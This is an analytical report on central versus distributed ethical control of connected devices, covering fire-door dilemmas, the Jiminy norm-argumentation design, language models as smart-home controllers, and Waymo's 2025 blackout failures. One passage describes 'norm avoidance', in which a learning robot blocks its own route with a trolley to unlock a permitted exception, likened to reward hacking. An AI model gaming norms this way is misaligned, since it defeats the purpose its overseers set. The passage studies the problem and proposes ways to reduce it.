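# Central and distributed ethical control of connected autonomous devices

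## Connected devices and the places where their ethical decisions can be made

Connected autonomous devices are physical objects, such as cars, doors, thermostats, cameras and robots, that act without a person giving each command and exchange data over a network. Some of their actions can harm people or override someone's wishes, so they fall within machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave in morally acceptable ways. Because the devices are networked, their ethical decisions can be made in several places. A company's server can decide for a great many devices, a controller in a building can decide for the devices there, each device can decide alone, or several devices can decide together. The first two arrangements are central control, in which one controller decides for many devices or approves what they do. The last two are distributed control, in which the devices themselves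 decide.

In a footnote to *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things*, a review of the ethical problems of connected devices, Loke (2019) gives the example of a smart door that can open during a fire to let someone through, but in doing so lets in smoke that may harm other people. He compares this to the dilemma of a self-driving car that can avoid one pedestrian only by hitting others, and leaves it unresolved. The door's owner and maker could have a part in the decision, as could the alarm system and dozens of other doors that are probably in the same building.

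Suppose the door separates a smoky corridor with one person in it from a stairwell with *n* people. The person in the corridor has a 50% chance of dying if the door stays shut and a 5% chance if it opens. Opening it lets smoke into the stairwell, which raises each person's risk of dying there from 2% to 10%. Expected deaths are then 0.50 + 0.02*n* with the door shut and 0.05 + 0.10*n* with it open, and the two are equal when *n* is about 5.6. If the aim is to minimize expected deaths, the door should open when there are five people in the stairwell and stay shut when there are six. The decision therefore depends on *n*, which a smoke sensor on the door cannot measure. The aim is also open to dispute, and better sensors cannot settle that dispute. A norm is a rule about what someone or something ought, ought not or may do in given circumstances. Under the norm "never shift danger from one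 person onto another", the door would stay shut even with only one person in the stairwell.

### What counts as a connected device

Loke identifies four parts of a connected device: a network connection, sensors, some computing ability, and actuators, which change the device's physical surroundings. In 2016 Jeff Voas, a computer scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gave nearly the same list: sensing, computing, communication and actuation. His example is a living-room light that goes off when the room is empty. A motion detector takes a reading, a communications channel carries it, software turns the raw data into information, and a "decision trigger" determines whether the light goes off. Voas's slides for NIST define a decision trigger as a conditional expression that triggers an action. The trigger could run in the lamp, in a box in the hall or in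 a data centre. The same is true of the fire door's trigger, although its condition is harder to write.

Other definitions are looser. NIST's *IoT device* entry requires only one sensor or actuator and one network interface, so a thermometer that reports the temperature qualifies. The same definition appears in the US IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020. NIST's *IoT Definitions* (2023) explains the choice: "There are many definitions for IoT, so we picked one and moved on." The four-part definition works better for ethical purposes because only an action can be permitted or forbidden. Sending data is also an action, though, and using a camera that only captures and uploads images can still wrong people. The internet of things consists of these devices and the local controllers and remote services they depend on. Ethical control is whatever determines, on moral grounds, which of its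 possible actions a device may take, must take or should prefer.

### Four places for the decision

The simplest place to make an ethical decision is on the device itself. A rule in the door's own processor, such as "unlatch when the corridor side gets too hot", needs no network, so it keeps working when the network fails, but it relies on very little information. Small devices also have limited batteries, which can force a moral trade-off. Loke gives the example of a tracker on a lost person who has dementia. Frequent transmission gives searchers a precise position but may exhaust the battery before they arrive, while infrequent transmission keeps the tracker running but gives only a rough position.

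A hub is a controller that commands the devices inside a home, building or site, so it is a small-scale form of central control. In the burning building, it may receive the alarm signals, readings from every door and perhaps a count of the people on the stairs, which would supply the missing *n*. It can also take actions that a single door cannot, such as opening a different exit, and sometimes one of these removes the dilemma. Loke makes a similar point about a self-driving car whose passenger has a heart attack. Speeding up would endanger pedestrians, but if the car reports the emergency to traffic management, the road may be cleared so that the car does not need to speed.

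Decisions can also be made in a remote service, further from the devices. Its operator, the company or public body that runs it, can command or update the devices from a distance. Voas's slides list clouds among the resources that supply computing power local components may lack, and a remote service could also learn from fires in many buildings. But sending the request and receiving the answer takes time, during which the corridor fills with smoke. *Challenges in designing ethical rules for Infrastructures in Internet of Vehicles* (Iqbal, 2025) describes roadside units, which are cameras, toll readers and similar equipment that exchange data with passing cars. Each unit can compute locally to save time and use the cloud when local resources fall short.

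Finally, a group of devices can decide with no controller above it. The doors on one staircase could exchange readings and decide, perhaps by vote, which of them should open. More simply, one of Iqbal's roadside units near an accident alerts the neighbouring unit, which warns the cars around it. To decide jointly, devices also need an agreed procedure and some reason to believe the messages they receive. Loke asks how a vehicle could tell that a message to make way is authentic, and raises the possibility that cars from one manufacturer might collude to disadvantage other brands.

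Real designs will often combine these places. The door might handle easy cases itself and escalate hard ones, passing them to the hub, a remote service or a person. It then needs a fallback, a rule for what to do when it cannot reach the controller it normally relies on. Fire can cut cables and cause a network partition, a break that leaves groups of devices unable to reach each other or the centre. In that case, whoever wrote the fallback has already made the ethical decision, probably months before the fire.

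### Setting, applying and checking norms

Ethical control involves three jobs, which the text so far has grouped together as "the decision". Someone has to set the norms, such as minimizing expected deaths or not shifting danger from some people to others. Something has to apply them to the case, which for the door means estimating the risks and working out whether to open. Someone or something also has to check the result and correct any fault in the calculation or the norm.

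Engineers already divide control in a similar way in computer security. A NIST guide to access control describes separate components for administering policies, deciding on requests and enforcing decisions. The parallel is partial, because enforcement carries out a decision and does not review it. *A Framework for Ethical Judgment of Smart City Applications* (Shi, 2025) likewise treats the source of ethical rules separately from the process that uses them to detect violations.

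For the fire door, each job can be central or distributed:

| Job | Central version | Distributed version |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the norm | A fire authority or the maker issues one norm for every door | The people responsible for each building choose the norm for their own doors |
| Applying it | A hub or remote service works out the answer and sends a command | Each door works it out from its own readings, or neighbouring doors settle it together |
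| Checking and correcting | The operator collects records from all doors and sends out corrections | Staff in each building test their doors and override them |

A choice in one row does not determine the choice in another. For example, a fire authority could set the norm, the door could apply it on the spot, and the operator could review the records afterwards. That arrangement would be hard to describe as simply central or simply distributed. The distinction also shows when critics of central control have different complaints. Someone worried about a slow connection objects to a distant server working out each answer, but may accept a single national norm. Others may not mind where the answers are computed, but object to the national norm because they dislike a manufacturer imposing its morality on every household.

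The jobs of setting and applying norms overlap in borderline cases. Iqbal imagines a roadside sensor that is allowed to capture only number plates. This rule works well in ordinary cases, but if a fugitive drives past in a stolen car, a picture of the driver would help. The sensor software or police officer that grants an exception is applying the old norm and, in effect, setting a new one.

Iqbal proposes a mixed arrangement. Roadside units could go on computing locally, while law enforcement agencies would license third-party hardware and software, regularly monitor the units' procedures, and hold the sole right to monitor or change the information passing through them. His worry about attacks gives some support to outside checking. An attacker might alter a toll reader's rule so that it photographs drivers and sends the attacker the pictures, and the reader would then apply the altered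 rule perfectly. But Iqbal offers no test of the scheme, and it is awkward that the agencies that issue speeding fines from roadside cameras would also inspect the cameras.

### Ethics built in beforehand and ethics worked out by the machine

A door can behave ethically because its designers ruled out other behavior, or because its software works out what the norms require. The philosopher James Moor (2009) draws this distinction in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* as part of a broader classification. Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions merely have ethical consequences, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, such as cash machines that must pay out the right amount and aircraft systems that warn pilots of the ground. Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical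 information about a variety of situations and find reasonable resolutions when principles conflict. Moor describes them as acting from ethics and not merely according to it. Full ethical agents, of which normal adult humans are his prime example, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

A door that always unlatches when the alarm sounds is an implicit ethical agent. A door with software that interprets a duty to rescue and a duty not to endanger, and resolves conflicts between them, would be an explicit one. The expected-deaths formula is harder to classify. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, argue that a machine that picks the action with the highest utility from a table of numbers is still only implicit, because the calculation involves no autonomous reasoning about ethics.

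They also object that Moor's test depends on a machine's internal reasoning, which is often too complex or opaque for a regulator to inspect. Their alternative takes the standpoint of an outside observer. A machine meets an expectation implicitly if it cannot violate it. They set two conditions for explicit agency. First, some theory of which actions count as ethical must partly predict the machine's behaviour, and do so better than any known rival. Second, it must be impossible to guarantee that the machine will always choose one of those actions. Their example is a robotic floor cleaner near a toddler and a flight of stairs. If the maker can prove that the cleaner will never push the child down the stairs, it is implicitly ethical. If the maker can show only that the cleaner takes the consequences into account and would generally avoid pushing the child, it may be explicitly ethical.

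This has the odd result, which Dyrkolbotn and colleagues accept, that a machine stops being an explicit ethical agent once its good behaviour becomes certain. They argue that giving up the guarantee is justified because most important norms are too vague and too dependent on context to apply without judgement. For example, a car may need to break a traffic rule to avoid a serious accident. Their distinction also affects liability. A toaster that electrocutes someone is plainly defective, but a machine trusted to exercise judgement can do harm without being defective in that sense.

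Neither kind of agent is tied to a particular place. The maker of the door that always unlatches may have set that norm centrally for every door it sells. An explicit ethical reasoner could run on one remote server and send commands to thousands of simple latches.

### What the internet of things adds

Besides fire-door dilemmas, Loke's review covers unsecured consumer devices, health devices, hackable vehicles, robots, biased algorithms, cooperation among devices and the loss of user choice. In one experiment he reports, researchers flew a drone to within 100 metres of a building, infected its light bulbs through a weakness in their wireless protocol and made them flash "SOS". An attacker who took over a door this way would control its ethical decisions, whatever norms it came with. Loke also describes another smart door, trained to recognise fair-skinned people, that might not open for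 dark-skinned people. Moving that door's decision to a hub would not help if the hub ran the same recognition software.

Loke compares remedies including programming rules into devices, letting users adjust "ethics settings", opening algorithms to inspection, testing behaviour from outside, public negotiation of trade-offs and codes of ethics for developers. Another is "enveloping", which means restricting a machine's surroundings so that it can cope with them. For the fire door, a lobby with a second door might do more good than any moral software, because less smoke could follow a person through. Loke concludes that a combination of remedies is likely to be useful. His comparison lists advantages and difficulties but does not measure results, and he acknowledges that writing rules does not settle who decides what is ethical. The later journal version, *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour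 in the Internet of Things*, lists ten things that ethical devices should do, including making justifiable moral decisions, communicating securely and respecting privacy.

Six features of the internet of things matter throughout this report. There are very many devices, so actions that are harmless individually can add up to harm. The devices come from different makers, and Iqbal notes that vendors of communication services each have their own rules on security, privacy and access to data. Many devices have small processors, which leave little room for moral reasoning; Loke mentions some too weak to encrypt their messages. Devices stay in service for a long time, in places such as walls and street lights, and need updates. Several stakeholders, meaning parties whose norms or interests bear on a device's behaviour, may have a claim on the same device. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement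 Learning Agent* (2026) gives the user, law enforcement and the manufacturer as examples. Because some choices must be made in under a second, its design replaces these people with software "avatars" that hold each party's rules. Devices also affect bystanders who have not consented, such as the driver in Iqbal's paper whose car and number plate are recorded by a roadside unit against the driver's wishes.

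Even a careful scheme can easily leave out bystanders. *Respectful Things* (2026) proposes respect for end-users as the guiding idea for devices in bedrooms and bathrooms and on the body, but a guest in the house may not be an end-user. Shi discusses a shared face-recognition camera at the entrance to an apartment complex, which some residents want for security and others oppose because they fear misuse of their images. Shi's principle is that a shared device should not create competing preferences among residents or benefit some while disadvantaging others. Taken strictly, that would rule out many shared devices, including the fire door, since the person in the corridor and the people on the stairs want different things from it. Two of Shi's other principles are more practical. Residents should have the authority to request action against undesirable or unlawful outcomes, and government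 should oversee devices or enforce minimum safety standards. Residents and a central body would then share the work of checking devices.

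## One controller that decides for many devices

A central controller can send devices rules to follow, answer their requests for permission, or issue every command itself. In the fire door example, if a fire authority wants doors to minimize expected deaths, the operator can turn this norm into software and send it to every door. The programmers have to express the norm in terms of something a door can sense, such as the temperature on each side, and accept that the door will sometimes choose wrongly. But the door then needs the network only when the rule changes.

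A door that asks permission sends the controller a description of the situation and its options, then waits for an answer. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) proposes a software component that could handle such requests, named Jiminy after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience. Jiminy holds the norms of several stakeholders and first checks whether any of them applies to the device's choice. If none does, the device carries on with its ordinary program. If one does, Jiminy looks for an option that every stakeholder's norms recommend, and it weighs arguments against each other only if no option satisfies everyone. In the paper's example, a smart building that runs a hospital detects smoke and can sound the fire alarm or alert the nurses' station. If all the norms recommend the alarm, Jiminy returns that answer.

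In the extended abstract of *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues describe how Jiminy's control over a device depends on whether the device can reason about ethics. If it can't, Jiminy acts as an "ethical governor" that labels actions so that the device avoids the unethical ones. The result is an implicit ethical agent in Moor's sense. If the device can reason about ethics, Jiminy is only an adviser, and the device uses its recommendation as one input to its own reasoning. A maker could install a copy of Jiminy in each device, so Jiminy is a form of central control only when many devices consult the same copy.

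When a hub issues every command, the devices decide nothing. Voas's motion detector would only send readings to the hub, which would switch his lamp on or off. The hub needs constant readings, and somebody has to specify how it should respond to them. Until recently that meant writing automation rules one by one, which many householders can't manage.

### Language models as home controllers

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can turn an ordinary request into commands for devices. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) tested six of these models as controllers for Home Assistant, a popular open-source program for running smart homes.

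Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez's main test used 250 requests from HomeBench, a collection of 175,000 smart home test cases. All 250 came from its hardest category, in which each request involves several devices and mixes instructions the home can carry out with ones it cannot. The best model in HomeBench's original tests had scored 38% in this category. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez compared each model's commands with the correct ones and calculated an F1 score, which falls when a model omits a correct command or adds a wrong one. With no preparation, the models scored between 34.3% (Gemma 2 27B) and 86.7% (gpt-oss-120b). Automatically tuning the prompts on worked examples raised the best score to 89.9%, achieved by one of xAI's Grok models. The researchers also tried ReAct and Reflexion, two methods that let a model act in steps and check the result of each step before taking the next. The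 Grok model was the only one that scored higher with both methods than with no preparation.

F1 gives partial credit, so a score of 90% does not mean that nine requests in ten went entirely right. That level of accuracy may be tolerable for lamps but would be less so for locks.

A second, smaller test bears more directly on safety. It has 25 cases of something going wrong in the home, in ten categories that include power failures, disagreeing sensors, network partitions and threats to life. No model averaged above 48.6% under any method. Averaged over the six models, the unprepared versions scored 43.4%, ReAct 43.5% and Reflexion 42.3%, and the margin of error on each model's score was between 5 and 10 points. These figures give little support to Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez's conclusion that step-by-step methods do better on these failures, or to their recommendation to use them for that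 purpose. The researchers chose most of the models partly for their low cost. Stronger models were available, including Claude Opus 4.7, which they used to write the failure cases.

Neither test measured moral judgement, because a model scored well if it produced the expected commands, whether or not they were ethical. The safeguards in the live trial were access controls. The researchers gave the model limited tools and a temporary access token that a user could revoke at any time. They blocked its access to the operating system and network settings, and connected no critical devices. When they asked for information from the restricted areas, the model tried to get it with the tools it had and failed. These precautions were sensible, but the trial offers no direct evidence about letting a language model control a fire door, which is a critical device.

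The trial also shows that a hub can be less local than it looks. The researchers' own machine ran out of memory when they tried to run the open models, so they used an online provider. The commands were therefore generated in a distant data centre before software in the home sent them to the devices.

### The case for central control

The simplest argument for a central controller is that it treats similar cases the same way. Suppose fires break out in two identical buildings, each with one person in the corridor and three on the stairs. The first building's doors are set to minimize expected deaths. Using the earlier figures, opening the door lowers expected deaths from 0.56 to 0.35, so it opens. The second building's landlord bought doors from a maker whose norm is never to shift danger from one person to another, so the door stays shut. The person in the second corridor is therefore ten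 times as likely to die as the person in the first, because of the landlord's choice of supplier. A single norm for all doors would remove that difference, but the norm could still be a bad one, and people who objected to it could not move to a building with a different one.

A central controller also has more information than any single device. A hub that receives readings from every door can detect that one temperature sensor disagrees with its neighbours and is probably broken. An operator with thousands of cars can notice that thirty of them have mishandled similar unusual junctions and probably share a fault, whereas a single incident would have looked like bad luck.

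Central control also makes auditing easier. An inspector who wants to know how a thousand doors will behave can read one set of norms instead of testing each one. Jiminy would make this even easier, because Liao and colleagues want each stakeholder's norms to be public so that other stakeholders can challenge them. The advantage shrinks if the controller is a language model, because its behaviour comes from training and there is no list of norms that an inspector could read and rely on.

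Finally, a central controller can correct every device at once. In November 2026, California regulators banned Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in American cities, from the state's freeways after a string of incidents. In one, a Waymo tried to pass a police car that was weaving slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic. On 18 November, Waymo suspended freeway trips across the whole country. Two days later, it recalled its vehicles because they had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. As Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the company carried out the recall through a software update, so the taxis stayed in service. Within three days, Waymo had withdrawn a permission from every car and begun to change the software that made the restriction necessary. If the cars had been independently owned and programmed,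 each owner would have had to do both. Hogan was writing the day after the recall, too soon to know whether the update had fixed the faults.

The same episode exposes a weakness in centrally written rules. Hogan points out that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of following rules. A police officer who waves a car through a red light overrides the ordinary rule, and the car's programmers cannot list every such situation in advance. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving is not an officer, or if the officer's detour leads onto a freeway that the car is not allowed to use. In the freeway case, two public authorities have given the car incompatible instructions, so somebody has to choose a norm for whose instruction prevails.

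### Whose norms the centre applies

Makers are the default choice, since they write the software, know best what the machine can do and often carry the liability. But a maker has to sell its product, which gives it a reason to favour the customer over the bystander, who can object only after an accident. Liao and colleagues argue more generally that if any one stakeholder alone defines what counts as moral behaviour, the system will benefit that stakeholder and neglect the interests of others.

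Users could choose instead, for example through the adjustable ethics settings that Loke discusses. This seems right for a thermostat that balances comfort against cost in its owner's home, but wrong for a car, because much of the risk falls on other people. Users also have no time to think during an emergency, and a setting they chose months earlier may not fit it.

A collective decision, through legislation or public consultation, would give bystanders a say. But people want different things in different roles. Liao and colleagues cite research on cars that would run into a wall and kill their one passenger to save several pedestrians. People favour such cars when they think as pedestrians, but would not want to buy one. A legislature that followed public opinion might require a car that the public refuses to buy, and if driverless cars turn out to be safer than human drivers, that refusal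 would lead to more deaths. Anyone using opinion surveys must also decide whom to ask, and what to do when the answers show no clear majority.

The remaining possibility is to build machines specifically to make moral decisions and instruct other devices. Such a machine might learn from human choices or reason from principles, but people still have to decide which choices or principles it uses. The norms would therefore still come from its makers, if they decide, or from its users, if it copies them.

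Who sets the priorities can depend on the device. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019), the first account of the Jiminy design, suggests that users could be free to set them for a system that cannot do great harm, such as a smart home. An aircraft's autopilot would need stricter treatment. The paper's main proposal, however, is for each stakeholder to write its own norms and for software to combine them when a decision comes up, so that no single party has to be chosen.

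### A teenager, some marijuana and three sets of norms

Their example is a family home with internal cameras and a system that monitors air quality. One day the house detects signs of marijuana in a teenager's room, in a place where possession is illegal. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The family, the maker and the law have each supplied norms, and each norm serves one or more values:

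| Source | Norm | Value served |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | A child who smokes marijuana is behaving badly | Health |
| Parents | If a child behaves badly, alert the parents | Responsibility |
| Parents | Once the parents know about bad behaviour, do not alert the police | Autonomy |
| Maker | Do good to customers | Customers' good |
| Maker | Obey the law | Legality |
| Maker | To do good to customers, do not report them to the police unless the law requires it | Privacy |
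| Law | A minor who smokes marijuana is behaving illegally | Health, legality |
| Law | If there is illegal behaviour, alert the police | Legality |

The child adds the claim that if the marijuana is for a medical purpose, it does not follow that smoking it is illegal. Liao and colleagues construct five arguments from all this and the house's observations.

- A, from the parents: do not alert the police, because this is bad behaviour, the parents should hear of it, and once they have, the police should not.
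- B, from the law: alert the police, because this is illegal behaviour.
- C, from the maker: do not alert the police, because that would not be good for the customers.
- D, from the child: the smoking is medical, so the conclusion that it is illegal does not follow.
- E, from the house's observations: the smoking is recreational.

The next step is to work out which arguments attack which. A and B attack each other because they reach opposite conclusions, and so do B and C. D attacks the step in B from smoking to illegality. It shares B's premise that the child is smoking marijuana, and its conclusion is not that the police should stay away. E attacks D by contradicting its assumption that the purpose is medical.

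Jiminy then looks for sets of arguments that can be accepted together. A set qualifies if no argument in it attacks another and if, whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument back. Jiminy keeps only the qualifying sets that would no longer qualify if any further arguments were added.

Nothing attacks E, so E belongs to every acceptable set. E defeats D, and no other argument defends D, so D is excluded. B conflicts with both A and C, which are compatible because they both support leaving the police out. The acceptable sets are therefore {B, E}, under which the house alerts the police, and {A, C, E}, under which it alerts only the parents. These sets would be the same even if C did not attack B, because A still attacks B. One could fairly argue that C should not attack B, since the maker's norm makes an exception where the law requires a report.

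The outcome depends on E. Without it, nothing would attack D, so D would defeat B. The only acceptable set would then be {A, C, D}, which rules out calling the police regardless of anyone's values. The house has to use cameras and air sensors to tell medical from recreational smoking, and Liao and colleagues assume that it can turn sensor data into such facts. A mistake here could send the police to the home of a sick child.

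### How the ranking of values decides the case

To choose between the two sets, Jiminy compares the values that they serve. {B, E} serves health and legality. {A, C, E} serves health, responsibility, autonomy, privacy and the customers' good. E adds no values because it is a claim about facts. Liao and colleagues assume the following ranking:

Legality ≥ Responsibility ≥ Privacy ≥ Autonomy ≥ Customers' good ≥ Health

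They then compare whole sets of values using what they call the democratic principle. Set V₁ ranks at least as high as set V₂ if, for every value in V₂, some value in V₁ ranks at least as high. {B, E} serves legality, which ranks at least as high as every other value, so its values rank at least as high as those of {A, C, E}. The reverse is not true, because {A, C, E} serves no value that ranks as high as legality. Jiminy therefore selects {B, E}, and the house alerts the police.

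Now swap the top two values and leave the rest alone:

Responsibility ≥ Legality ≥ Privacy ≥ Autonomy ≥ Customers' good ≥ Health

The sensors, norms and arguments are the same as before, but {A, C, E} now passes because responsibility ranks at least as high as both legality and health. {B, E} fails because neither of its values ranks as high as responsibility. The house therefore alerts the parents but not the police.

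When a ranking puts all the values in a single order, the democratic principle compares only the highest-ranked value in each set. The police get a call if legality comes first, but not if responsibility, privacy, autonomy or the customers' good does. If health comes first, the sets tie, because both serve it. Of the 720 possible strict rankings of six values, 120 result in a call to the police, 480 keep the matter within the family and 120 end in a tie. "Democratic" is an odd name for this principle, because it ignores the fact that one set serves five values and the other two, and that the parents and the maker agree with each other against the law.

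Liao and colleagues also consider an "elitist" principle, which compares the lowest-ranked value in each set when all the values are in a single order. Under their original ranking, this produces a tie because both sets include health. The designers therefore have to choose a comparison rule as well as a ranking, and that choice can determine whether there is an answer.

The design does produce explanations. If asked why it alerted the police, the house could trace argument B back to the observation and the two legal norms, report that B's set won under the democratic principle, and go through the objections. The child would learn that D failed because the smoking was recreational. The parents would get a less satisfying answer. A fails because Jiminy accepted B, and Jiminy could accept B only by rejecting A. Only the ranking breaks this circle, so an honest explanation to the parents would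 have to include the fact that someone had ranked legality above their responsibility for their child.

### Ranking the stakeholders instead

The 2023 version of Jiminy drops the single ranking because people may never agree on one. Liao and colleagues compare the stakeholders to independent countries, none of which has authority over the rest. This version resolves a dilemma in up to three stages, moving to the next only if the conflict persists. It first compares the stakeholders' arguments, then combines their norms to see whether new arguments emerge, and finally applies rules about which stakeholder prevails in the circumstances.

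The running example is a smart speaker, made by a company registered in Norway, that detects signs of a grave danger to the public. Taken separately, the stakeholders disagree. The law's norms require the speaker to comply with the law, the maker's norms require it to collect data without permission, and the user's norms require it to protect the user's privacy. The user also has a norm to report grave dangers, but the privacy norm overrides it. When Jiminy combines all the arguments, two acceptable sets of arguments remain. Under one, the speaker should collect data without permission and report the danger, and under the other it should protect the user's privacy.

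In the next stage, one argument can combine norms from several stakeholders. Under the maker's norm, a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there. The law's norm requires companies doing business in Norway to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Together, these norms produce a new argument that the speaker must comply with the GDPR. This makes the dilemma worse, because Jiminy now has three acceptable sets instead of two. In a variation where the law permits companies doing business in Norway not to protect privacy, combining norms resolves the dilemma, and the speaker should comply with the law and report the danger.

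In the original case, Jiminy has to resort to rules about who prevails, and the example has three. The law outranks the maker whenever the device collects user data. The law also outranks the user if there is a grave danger, but otherwise the user outranks the law. If there is a danger, the law's arguments defeat the maker's demand for data and the user's demand for privacy. Defeating the privacy norm reinstates the user's other norm, so the speaker should comply with the law and the GDPR and report the danger. If there is no danger, the user's privacy norm prevails and there is nothing to report.

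This is better than a fixed ranking in one respect, since the law can prevail in emergencies without always prevailing. But the outcome now depends heavily on whether a recording counts as evidence of a grave danger. The example treats this as a fact, although Liao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people could dispute it. Someone also has to tell Jiminy which recommendations conflict. In the example, complying with the law conflicts with protecting privacy while complying with the GDPR does not, which is strange because the GDPR is itself a law meant to protect personal data. Liao and colleagues also take the rules about who prevails as given, as they did with the ranking of values in 2019.

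People have to identify every ethically sensitive situation in advance, so in principle they could settle each one before the device goes on sale and do without Jiminy. Liao and colleagues raise this objection and reply that stakeholders change during a device's life, and that Jiminy lets people add or remove a stakeholder while keeping track of who supported which decision. This is a good reply for houses, which usually change owners. A new family could replace the old family's norms without changing those of the maker or the law.

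### Training a device to follow the combined norms

Handwritten norms work poorly where situations vary endlessly, such as on a busy street. Reinforcement learning copes better with variety. A program tries actions, receives rewards for good results, and gradually learns a policy, which is a way of choosing its next action. However, the policy is hard to inspect, and the program may have learned to break a norm when doing so earns more reward. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* combines the two methods in a system called π-NoCCHIO. While the program learns, software advisors that represent the stakeholders argue about whether each norm applies in the current situation, and the program receives a verdict on whether it has committed a violation. The trials use simulated taxis, and the example norms include bans on speeding and on stopping in the road.

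Jiminy as a governor has to answer each time a sensitive case arises. Training with π-NoCCHIO could move this central control to an earlier stage, because a device could learn from the advisors' verdicts beforehand and then act without asking, more like the door that received its rule in advance. The thesis also presents an algorithm that extracts from data the reasons for which a norm does or does not apply, so that people need not list every exception themselves.

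Exceptions create a risk that the thesis calls norm avoidance. It compares this to reward hacking, where a program earns its reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. Suppose a delivery robot may use a hospital's staff corridor only when something blocks its normal route. A robot rewarded for speed might learn to block that route with a trolley. It would then satisfy every norm while doing what the norms were meant to prevent. The thesis proposes ways to reduce this behaviour in learning systems. A device that merely follows Jiminy's recommendations is less likely to behave this way because it doesn't pursue rewards, but its users might exploit the exceptions themselves. For example, a teenager who knew about the medical exception could falsely tell the house that it applied.

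### The ranking that someone has to supply

Jiminy lets a family, a company and a legislature each contribute norms without sharing a moral theory. The software can work out which norms conflict and report whose norm prevailed. With a fixed rule in the maker's software, the parents would have no norm of their own in the system and no way to find out why the system had called the police. But Liao and colleagues left realistic case studies to future work, along with the question of what sort of document a family would have to write to make its norms usable. They also assume that each stakeholder's values will stay the same for as long as the system runs, which may not hold for parents with teenagers.

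The larger assumption is that someone has already decided which values, or which stakeholders, come first. Liao and colleagues expect certification authorities to supply the values and priorities when they approve a system for sale. That is a collective decision made through a public body, so it brings back the problems of collective decisions, including the conflict between what voters want and what buyers want. The order of submission could also matter, because if the maker's norms and the legal norms have to be submitted first, a user who has read them can write norms designed to win. Liao and colleagues suggest that the stakeholders could argue about the ranking in a further round, using the same methods. But if that round also ended with two acceptable sets, Jiminy would need another ranking to choose between them.

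## Delay, outage and shared error under central control

A central controller can cause harm even when everyone accepts its norms, because devices have to reach it and wait for its answers. This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when Waymo's driverless taxis stood at junctions where the traffic lights were out, waiting for remote staff to reply.

### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electrical substation cut the power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, which Fortune (2025) put at nearly a third of the local utility's customers. Traffic lights went out across the affected area. Waymo's cars had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers all stop and then take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car sent remote staff a request to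 confirm that it should go. The cars therefore combined two of the arrangements from the previous section, a rule sent in advance and requests for permission.

Waymo (2026) gave the timings in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. The first signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some cars waited in place for a reply, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park its cars or call them back.

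Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. In more than 96% of them, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. The count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that seems to be the number of stops rather than cars.

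According to SFCTA's summary of a city hearing on 2 March 2026, officials said at least three Waymo cars had directly hindered the emergency services. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo said the surge in requests had slowed the hotline as well, so the people trying to correct the centre's failure had to go through the same overloaded centre.

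Waymo made the cars wait as a precaution, because a car that is unsure about a junction might enter it at the wrong moment. This is sensible for one car on a quiet evening, since half a minute's delay does little harm and a collision could kill someone. But it depends on the reply coming quickly and the waiting car not being in anyone's way, and neither was reliably true during the blackout.

### The queue in numbers

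Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, as of February 2026. If the same figures held in December and each request took 30 seconds to answer, the staff could answer 140 requests a minute. If 800 cars sent requests at the same moment, the last car would wait about 5.7 minutes (800 ÷ 140), and the average car about half as long. The 30 seconds and the 800 simultaneous requests are assumptions, though about 800 cars were in the area at some point.

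The real waits could have been shorter. Waymo says a reply normally takes "a matter of seconds", and the requests probably came in over many minutes. The waits could also have been longer, because the staff had to help cars in other cities too. If only half the staff were free for San Francisco, the last car would wait 11.4 minutes. A car that gets its answer may also reach another dark signal two streets later and ask again.

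The order in which staff answer requests also affects delay. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Answering the fifth car in a line does nothing until the first car moves. Smith speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. A company that treats each car as independent may be unable to identify the one car whose release would free the others.

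Reducing the number of requests can shorten the wait more than adding staff. Doubling the staff to 140 cuts the longest wait from 5.7 minutes to 2.9. If the cars handle nine in ten cases without help, 80 requests remain, and the original 70 staff can clear them in 34 seconds. Most of the changes Waymo has described aim to reduce requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context so that they send fewer requests. An alert also warns the company when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. At the hearing, a Waymo manager said that the company had also improved its staffing for large incidents, but gave no numbers.

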